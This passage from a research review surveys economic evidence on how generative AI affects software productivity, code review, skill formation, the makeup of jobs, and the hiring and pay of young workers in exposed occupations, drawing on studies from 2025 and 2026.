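|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | (starting point) | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 54 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
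| Projects | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Suppose the previous stage produces A times as much as before and people put in the same effort. Then, with the values that fit the autocomplete figures best,

Output of the next stage, relative to before = [0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

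The 0.75 measures how heavily a stage relies on the previous stage's output. The power of −3 follows from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means more code is a poor substitute for the human work of assembling and checking it.

If AI could write unlimited code at no cost, the term with A would vanish and the next stage would grow by at most 59 percent. Applying the formula to each later stage gives an increase in releases of less than 10 percent, about what autocomplete had already achieved. Agents have done better because they also help with commits and pull requests. Under this model, making AI even faster at writing code would add little to final output, but a modest improvement in a later stage could add a lot.

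The model fits five measured increases with two numbers and assumes that every stage works in the same way, so Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so at busy times. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a 23 percent increase in commits. Even if timing caused that whole increase, it would explain only a small part of the 180 percent increase. But it is about as large as the gain in releases from agents that work alongside the developer. The researchers found a smaller bias at the later stages, but the figure for releases is still the least certain.

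Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a larger share of them have hardly any users. The new apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to discover them. So far, these marketplaces show no sign of the extra demand behind a productivity effect. The marketplaces leave out software that firms write for themselves, which may be where AI helps most.

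### Review as the limit on output

Suppose ten programmers together write 40 changes a week and have time to check 50. If AI doubles the number they write to 80, they can still check only 50, so the team's output rises by 25 percent. To get more out of the tool, the team can move people from writing to checking, check less carefully, or let software do some of the checking.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of accepted pull requests per person within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and the firm reached its target after ten months.

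AI may not have caused all of the increase. Compared with colleagues in the same month, developers produced about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI and about 46 percent more at the level of use in April 2026. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may use AI more. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it AI caused. They found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the pull requests became larger.

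The number of pull requests at the firm rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. They commented on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, and approved many of the others without comment.

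In the framework's terms, these figures show reinstatement followed quickly by displacement. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell, but their number grew by roughly two-thirds because there was so much more code. AI had thus increased the human work of checking, but within months software was also doing much of it. This supports the objection that AI may learn new tasks about as fast as they appear, although one firm that was unusually keen on AI is weak evidence for the whole economy.

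The quality of the software did not obviously suffer. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written code was not followed by unusually many repairs. Neither measure would detect a fault that surfaces a year later or code that nobody understands well enough to change. AI use also creates work for other people. According to Scientific American, engineers help colleagues finish incomplete programs made with AI, and maintainers of some open-source projects lose time to poor AI-written submissions.

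Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Measuring time alone leaves out this cost and therefore overstates the productivity effect.

Demirer and colleagues disagree with He and colleagues about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out and saw their gains jump after the release of a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models matter more than practice. He and colleagues found that gains at the firm with the target grew with each developer's use, and that AI users did not pull ahead of non-users after any new model. By then, however, very few developers worked without AI, so the comparison is weak. If better models are the main cause, other firms may see the gains as soon as they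 buy the tools, but if practice is, they will have to wait for their developers to gain experience.

### What workers learn

A tool may also change what people can do without it. When the support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study temporarily lost their AI assistant, the less experienced ones kept their improvements, according to the Congressional Research Service. They had apparently learned from its suggestions how the best agents dealt with customers.

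Shen and Tamkin (2026), both from Anthropic, found the opposite among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a quiz afterwards they averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for those who had written the code by hand, and Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers need this skill to check AI-written code, so relying on AI may reduce the number of people able to do the checking that limits output.

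Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied a subject with AI did better on a later test without it. A single session raised the scores of those without AI by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), and AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained after a week. Some students broke the rule against using AI in the test, but excluding them still leaves an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations.

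*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked the assistant to explain ideas. Students who had it write for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. The survey also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved performance while people used it but lowered it by about 0.4 standard deviations afterwards, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, too, people who engaged with the AI's answers learned more than those who handed the work over. In all three cases people chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to learn from the start.

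Two further studies have similar findings and the same weakness. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.4 items a minute without it, compared with 3.9 for those who had not asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Skills grew more slowly where the records suggest that AI was replacing practice, except among users with links to elite competitions.

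In the framework, learning changes γ_L, people's productivity at a task. If the support agents' improvement lasts, the tool has made them more productive even when they aren't using it, and they can take that skill to another employer. If engineers become worse at finding errors while AI improves, their comparative advantage in checking shrinks and firms have more reason to automate it. Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or weeks, so they can't show which outcome will prevail over a career.

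## Evidence on the content of jobs

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper, regardless of what happens to the tasks around it. But employers hire a person to do a whole set of tasks for one wage, and splitting up those tasks can be expensive. A measured gain on one task is therefore weak evidence about the whole job.

Economists usually explain the boundaries of jobs by a trade-off, which *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) traces back to work from the 1970s. Narrow jobs let people specialise, but work then passes between more people and somebody has to coordinate it. AI can move the boundaries by reducing the effort needed to do tasks or to hand them over.

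### When a task can leave a job

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do it alone, leaving her the other. The firm's choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks. They call the bundle weak if that cost is low and strong if it is high.

Suppose a loan officer spends 30 minutes checking an applicant's accounts and 30 minutes discussing the loan with him. With an AI assistant, the checking takes 15 minutes, so each loan takes 45. AI could also do all the checking, but then the officer would have to learn what it found before talking to the applicant. If that takes 5 minutes, each loan needs only 35 minutes of her time, and the bank hands the checking over to AI. If it takes 25 minutes, each loan would need 55, so the bank keeps the checking in her job and has her use the assistant. To keep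 its officers as busy as before, the bank must make 71 percent more loans in the first case and 33 percent more in the second.

An exposure score would rate the checking the same in both cases. Garicano and colleagues conclude that a strong bundle protects jobs and workers' share of revenue, while a weak one exposes workers to the usual displacement if lower prices raise demand too little. On the line of tasks, a strong bundle means that a person keeps a task that AI could do more cheaply on its own.

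Garicano adds in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts, and that AI can help with this without replacing the people who do it. But AI can also make tasks easier to separate. If it writes a good summary of the accounts, the officer's 25 minutes of catching up may shrink to 5, and a strong bundle becomes a weak one. In a related model, Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can change how tasks are bundled into jobs without automating any of them, by preserving context when work changes hands.

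Gans also shows that a protected job may survive while the job below it is lost. Suppose a lawyer used to ask a paralegal to search for cases and now has AI do it. If running the search well requires knowing the client, the lawyer's job grows to include it, and the paralegal's may disappear.

A worker who keeps her job may still see her pay change. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, point out that when one task is automated, the others matter more, so the effect on a worker depends on her full set of skills. If reading accounts is automated, a loan officer who was best at that loses, while a colleague who was slow with accounts but good with applicants gains. This is in addition to Autor and Thompson's argument about whether the lost tasks were the easy or the hard ones. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the American think tank EIG, warns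 against judging a job by crossing its exposed tasks off a list, because the remaining tasks may expand.

### Chains of tasks

Firms may also give AI a task that people do better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, using a model in which production requires completing every step in a fixed order.

A worker can do a step by hand, or she can have AI do it, check the result and repeat until it is right. If a check takes 4 minutes and AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, the step takes 4 ÷ 0.9, or 4.4 minutes on average. AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last result. Such a chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so

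Expected time for a chain = time to check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is AI's chance of success at one step. The table gives their example of three steps, with the times read as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI's chance of success | Cheapest way to do this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
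| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | With AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI gets everything right in about a quarter of its attempts, but each attempt takes the worker just four minutes, and the worker never has to do step 1 by hand. AI does step 2 despite being bad at it because that step comes between step 1, which is slow by hand, and a result that is quick to check.

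The example assumes that a quick check of the final result catches mistakes made two steps earlier. If the worker needs more than about nine minutes to be sure, the chain takes longer than the separate steps did. Demirer and colleagues also assume that extra attempts cost the firm nothing, as under a flat subscription, though they argue that the same forces would operate if it paid for each one. The model also leaves out undetected mistakes, which would be more serious than the cost of extra attempts.

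The order of steps also matters. Suppose a job has four steps. AI does two of them fairly well (each takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70 percent of the time) and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the work takes about 24. Firms can thus use AI to very different degrees in two jobs with the same exposure score.

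Progress in AI then affects jobs in jumps. In this example, when the good steps are side by side, the firm starts to use AI once AI's success rate on them passes 61 percent. An improvement from 50 to 60 percent changes nothing, but a further improvement to 65 percent moves half the steps to AI.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores and records of Claude's use with the order of tasks in each workflow. They took the order from a business association's descriptions of standard processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Tasks done by AI clustered together more than chance would produce. Among similar tasks in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring tasks it also did. Workflows whose exposed tasks were scattered used less AI than others with the same total exposure. The evidence fits the theory, but neighbouring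 tasks also tend to share data and software, which could lead a firm to automate them together even if this did not reduce checking.

Chains could make jobs broader or narrower. They remove skilled work from a job, so one person can cover more of the process without expensive training. They can also make it easier to hand work over, which favours splitting it among more people. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which will happen.

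### Radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are a well-known example of a job that has survived automation of its central task. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists, but that their pay is high and hiring has since reached record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss difficult findings with them and take responsibility for the report.

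AI also reads scans less well in hospitals than in tests. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, developers usually train it on images with a clear diagnosis and leave out those that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. In a 2022 study, a program for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays did poorly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it.

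Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed over 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the tool 97 percent of the time when it reported no clot and 84 percent when it reported one. They rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. The number of scans grew by 16 percent, and the number each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled. Neither the speed of diagnosis nor patient mortality changed.

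If the last two volume figures cover the same scans, about two-fifths fewer radiologists were reading them in a typical month. Those no longer reading them may have moved to other scans, so this is not evidence of lost jobs, but it suggests that a job's tasks can stay together while workers divide the work differently. Radiologists' rising agreement with the tool is harder to interpret. They may have learned when to trust it or stopped looking as closely, and mortality is too coarse a measure to rule out the second explanation.

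The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a 2025 comment that Simon Willison quotes, suggests that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. As far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suspects that people find the idea plausible mainly for jobs they do not know well. The hospital evidence weakens his premise, since AI still fails on untidy images. The bundle model can also hold without radiologists beating AI at any task, as long as separating image reading from the rest of the job costs more than it saves. That may change as the tools improve.

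### New tasks in Denmark

To see whether such changes are common, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. With Statistics Denmark, the researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out.

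Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8 percent had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The figure was about 17 percent of users where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training. Among all workers without such support, 41 percent had used a chatbot at work, so about 3 percent of this group had new tasks from chatbots. With support, between 57 and 93 percent had used one, which implies that roughly 10 to 16 percent of workers had new tasks.

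About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as writing marketing copy with a chatbot. Another 35 percent involved checking AI's output or making sure its use was ethical and legal, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, a tenth had new tasks because of AI, mostly dealing with students who used it. Like catching scammers, detecting AI-written homework is new work, but it mainly restores what a school had before.

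Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they moved the time they saved to other tasks. About 30 percent spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Users earned more than similar non-users, by 9 percent where the employer encouraged use and 4 percent elsewhere, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay and hours had changed since November 2022. They found no difference, and their estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users, users who said they saved more than an hour a day, and users with new tasks.

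Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had the same total hours and wage bills as others, and they did not account for the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. In the framework's terms, displacement and reinstatement inside these workplaces either cancelled each other out or were too small to affect demand for labour.

Workers who report saving an hour a day do not earn more. Employers may not reward gains they did not pay for, workers may accept easier work in place of a raise, or they may overestimate the time they save. Fixed pay scales cannot fully explain the result, because developers and marketers, who negotiate individually, saw no larger pay gains than teachers. Consistent with the pay records, 98 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

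Comparing users with non-users cannot reveal an effect that falls on both equally. For instance, if customers used chatbots instead of hiring accountants, accountants might suffer equally whether or not they used AI themselves. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely so far, because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20 percent.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation had risen by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link between chatbot use and changing occupation was strongest in IT support and office work and absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of formal training. Users who switched moved towards better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

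This would fit the idea that AI gives people access to work they lacked the expertise for. But people who have just started a new occupation have more to ask a chatbot, so the switch may have led them to use AI. The 12 points are also a poor measure of what AI contributed, because people often change occupation for better pay, with or without AI, and the comparison group mostly stayed in the same occupation.

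### Task changes across Europe

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a survey of about 36,600 workers, covering all occupations in 35 European countries. They were interviewed face to face, mostly in the first half of 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, and national shares ranged from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

The survey asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks and whether it had created new ones. Twenty-four percent of all workers reported lost tasks and 34 percent reported new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report lost tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones.

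Henseke doubted that AI had caused these differences, since people whose jobs are already changing may be the ones who take up AI. To separate the two explanations, the study divides computer users into 344 groups, each a broad occupation in one country, and predicts each group's AI use from the occupation's exposure to AI and how common AI is in the country. If AI changes tasks, workers in exposed occupations should report more change than others, and the gap should be wider in countries where AI is more common.

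| Difference in the share reporting a change when AI use is 10 points higher | Tasks lost | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of groups | +1.9 points | +6.5 points |
| Allowing for differences between occupations | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| Allowing for occupations and countries | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Using predicted AI use | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Neither estimate in the last row is distinguishable from zero. Differences between occupations explain almost all of the simple link between AI use and lost tasks, since occupations such as IT and engineering have both high AI use and a lot of change in tasks. For new tasks, differences between occupations explain over a third of the link, and differences between countries explain nearly another third. Henseke concludes that early users fitted AI into their existing tasks. The design is probably biased towards finding an effect, because other digital technology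 may have spread in the same occupations and countries. But the survey records only whether people use AI, not how much, so occasional users dilute any effect among heavy users.

### Rewritten job advertisements

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied what employers ask for in a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one language model to extract three to ten tasks from each advertisement, and another to assess whether generative AI could halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if an ordinary chatbot could halve the time, and half if this would require extra software. Each advertisement's score runs from 0 to 1. One for a shop assistant scored 0.07, and one for a technical consultant scored 0.87.

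Average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they list fewer exposed tasks in the same kinds of jobs. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with a score of 0.6, and half are for drivers, with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.40. If the analysts' share then falls to 45 percent and their score to 0.56, the average falls to 0.362. The change in the hiring mix and the change in listed tasks would each have lowered the average by 0.020 alone. Together they lower it by 0.038, because the interaction between them adds back 0.002.

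Wang and colleagues did this calculation for thousands of combinations of occupation, industry and seniority, with 2021 as the starting point. The table shows the size of each part from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, as a percentage of the sum of all movements, ignoring their direction.

| | Hiring mix | Rewritten jobs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advertisements | 52 | 39.5 | 8.5 |
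| Junior | 60 | 18 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 48 | 45 | 7 |
| Senior | 71 | 24 | 5 |

Employers adjusted senior roles mostly by changing which ones they advertised. For junior roles, they more often changed hiring and job content together, for example by advertising more of a certain kind of job and removing tasks exposed to generative AI from it. Beginners may therefore find fewer openings for some kinds of job and different work in those that remain.

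The percentages describe a small change, a fall in average exposure of about 4 percent, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not observe which employers used AI, so they cannot show that AI caused the fall. Hiring for senior roles began to move away from exposed work in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out and while American interest rates were rising sharply. Finance and information, two of the most exposed sectors, are also sensitive to interest rates. When the researchers compared jobs only within the same sector, the hiring effect shrank but the rewriting effect stayed about the same. The rewriting is the better evidence of AI's influence, because employers have no obvious reason to take drafting out of a job description when interest rates rise.

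### Why the results differ

| | Denmark | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2024 | Mostly early 2024 | 2021 to mid-2025 |
| Coverage | 11 highly exposed occupations | All occupations | Advertised jobs |
| Evidence on tasks | New tasks that users attribute to chatbots | Tasks that workers say technology removed or created | Tasks that employers list |
| Way of isolating AI's effect on tasks | The user's own judgement | Predicted AI use | None |

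The European null result does not contradict the Danish one, because the European data were too imprecise to detect an effect of the Danish size. If chatbots gave 8 to 17 percent of users new tasks, a group whose AI use is 10 percentage points higher should have 0.8 to 1.7 points more people with new tasks. Henseke's best estimate is 1.0, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 4.

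The Danish figures may still be too high, because people can call a task new when only the method is new. A marketer who used to write copy by hand and now prompts a chatbot for it is doing an old task with a new tool, which the framework counts as augmentation or partial automation. Leaving out content production would reduce the 8 percent to about 5 and the 17 percent to about 10. Microsoft's randomized trial of Copilot found no sign of new responsibilities, though it ran for only six months.

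Advertisements describe the people an employer hopes to hire rather than the work its staff do. An employer can change its staff's work without advertising, or reuse an old description for a job that has changed. The measures also count different things. Dropping an exposed task from an advertisement lowers its score, but a worker who loses that task and gains no new one would not be counted among the Danes with new tasks.

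All three studies also mostly predate the use of agents for long stretches of work. The Danish questions were about chatbots, which usually leave the worker in charge of each step.

### Roles built around agents

Some companies have gone further. Humlum and Vestergaard mention Shopify, the online retail platform, which told its employees in 2025 that using AI was a basic expectation of every job. At Anthropic, staff who could no longer read everything their agents produced built tools to monitor them. The reason is that a person who has to check every step in a chain of AI steps can supervise only as much work as she can read, so a firm with many agents gains most by spacing the checks further apart.

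The software company that told its developers to double their output shows the same pressure. Human review used to be the last step there, but AI now does much of the reviewing. The developers had moved from writing code towards deciding what to build and approving the result. As in Gans's model, this widens the job for people who know the product well, and it removes some of the routine coding from which junior colleagues might have learned.

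Anthropic and the software company are unusually keen adopters, and neither compares the changed roles with similar ones it left alone, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from agents and how much from management's demand for more output.

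## Evidence on employment, hiring and pay

Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had the same hours and wage bills as other workplaces. Comparing workplaces cannot reveal losses or gains that affect them all equally, or jobs that appear elsewhere. Economists look for those effects by tracking employment and pay across whole occupations, industries and economies.

### What each comparison can show

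Most of these studies compare occupations with higher and lower exposure scores. Suppose AI eliminates 5 percent of jobs in the more exposed half of the economy, while cheaper services raise employment by 3 percent everywhere. Employment then falls by 2 percent in the more exposed half and rises by 3 percent in the other. The gap is 5 percentage points, although total employment has grown by half a percent. The comparison measures the displacement but not the productivity effect, which raised employment by the same percentage in both halves.

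The comparison can also exaggerate losses. Suppose the more exposed and less exposed groups are the same size, and 1 percent of workers in the more exposed group move to the less exposed one. Employment falls by 1 percent in the first group and rises by 1 percent in the second, a gap of 2 percentage points, although everyone still has a job.

Other designs have different blind spots:

| What the study compares | Displacement | Productivity effect | Reinstatement |
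|---|---|---|---|
| More and less exposed occupations | Visible, less any extra demand for the same occupation | Hidden where it reaches all occupations | Hidden where new tasks arise in other occupations |
| Tasks and occupations in firms that adopt AI | Visible | Visible as growth of the adopters, including business taken from rivals | Mostly hidden |
| Kinds of work on a freelance platform | Visible on the platform | Hidden where clients spend their savings elsewhere | Visible when clients ask for new kinds of work |
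| The mix of occupations over time | Visible only if large | Hidden | Visible only once the classification includes the new work |
| Established and new firms | Visible in established firms, less their growth | Mixed with the other effects | Partly visible in new firms, but late |

"Visible" here means only that the effect would change the numbers. Other events could change the same numbers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

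The best-known comparison of occupations is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and now covers the period to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, for a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It divides occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

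Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect total employment.

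Employers have mostly achieved this by hiring fewer people. Since 2022 both hiring and separations (workers leaving for any reason) have become rarer at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, but hiring fell more in the highly exposed ones. In the framework's terms, displacement would fall mainly on people who were never hired. California may be a partial exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), tracks job losses there through unemployment insurance claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by the same team with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers.

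The newest figures, as of October 21, 2026, come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the payroll study. Over the previous year, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.4 percent among young women and 3.1 percent among young men. It also fell by 3.6 percent among young women in the least exposed fifth, so exposure to AI cannot explain all of the decline.

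### Automating and augmenting uses

If displacement is causing the decline, the decline should be concentrated in occupations where AI takes over tasks. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation, which they call "complementary usage". They estimated how each kind of use relates to employment growth in an occupation, holding the other constant.

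For workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation is associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth since November 2022. The association weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 50. Augmentation has no clear association with young people's employment, but is associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. These results change little with later editions of the Index.

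This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why interest rates or remote work would hurt young people mainly in occupations where Claude users hand over whole tasks. But the labels are rough because they come from one company's chat logs and depend on where users happen to end a conversation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. A new accountant has plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically clear after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

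### Interest rates, over-hiring and older trends

The most direct challenge comes from *Looking for the Ladder* by Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, itself a large AI developer. They argue that the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the decline among software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and few firms could have reorganised their work so quickly.

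Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) suggests that higher interest rates may have reduced entry-level jobs more than AI has. It reports that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020, depends mostly on industries that produce goods and does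 not distinguish workers by age, so it may understate what the 2022 rate increases did to young office workers.

They concede part of the argument about timing. When they compare occupations within the same firm in the same month, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affects a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. Earlier versions of the paper used it for their headline results, a decline of 13 percent and later 16 percent. After they improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates still showed a decline but became less stable, and the latest version leads with the simpler estimate of 19 percent. That weakens the case that AI caused the decline, because the simpler estimate does not remove the effects of firms' other troubles.

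Another explanation is that employers hired too many people for exposed jobs during the pandemic and then cut back. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed that rise by late 2022, so a return to normal cannot account for the further drop of about 17 points since then. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was best known.

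A weak market for new workers is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* reports that the share of new college graduates in work has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023, in a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. When employers neither hire nor dismiss many people, recent graduates suffer most, and many of them were heading for exposed jobs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that similar relative declines accompanied the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

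Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the estimates most, reducing the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range, which is reasonable because the payroll data cannot separate these explanations.

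### How far the payroll result generalises

The firms in the payroll sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. For young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, and a change in the survey's population weights may explain part of that difference.

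Government payroll records show an effect of intermediate size. Meng and Chen report that a Census Bureau study by Tucker found a relative decline of 12.4 percent among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries by mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rates. Esposito and Zhang cite Revelio Labs, which analyses online career profiles and put the gap for the youngest workers at 20 percent in August 2026.

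There is good evidence that young people have fallen behind in white-collar work exposed to AI. There is moderate evidence that AI has contributed to this since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Pay

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the number of workers is fixed, so weaker demand lowers wages. In the payroll data, however, employers have hired fewer people and changed pay very little. Among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay has grown slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this is true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits has no clear relation to exposure. These pay differences are small compared with the gap of about 20 percentage points in employment growth.

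Employers rarely cut pay or starting salaries in the short run, so hiring may adjust before pay does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI may remove expert tasks from some jobs and easy tasks from others, which would push pay in opposite directions. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, conclude the opposite, that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. They compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and find a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, but no detectable effect on employment.

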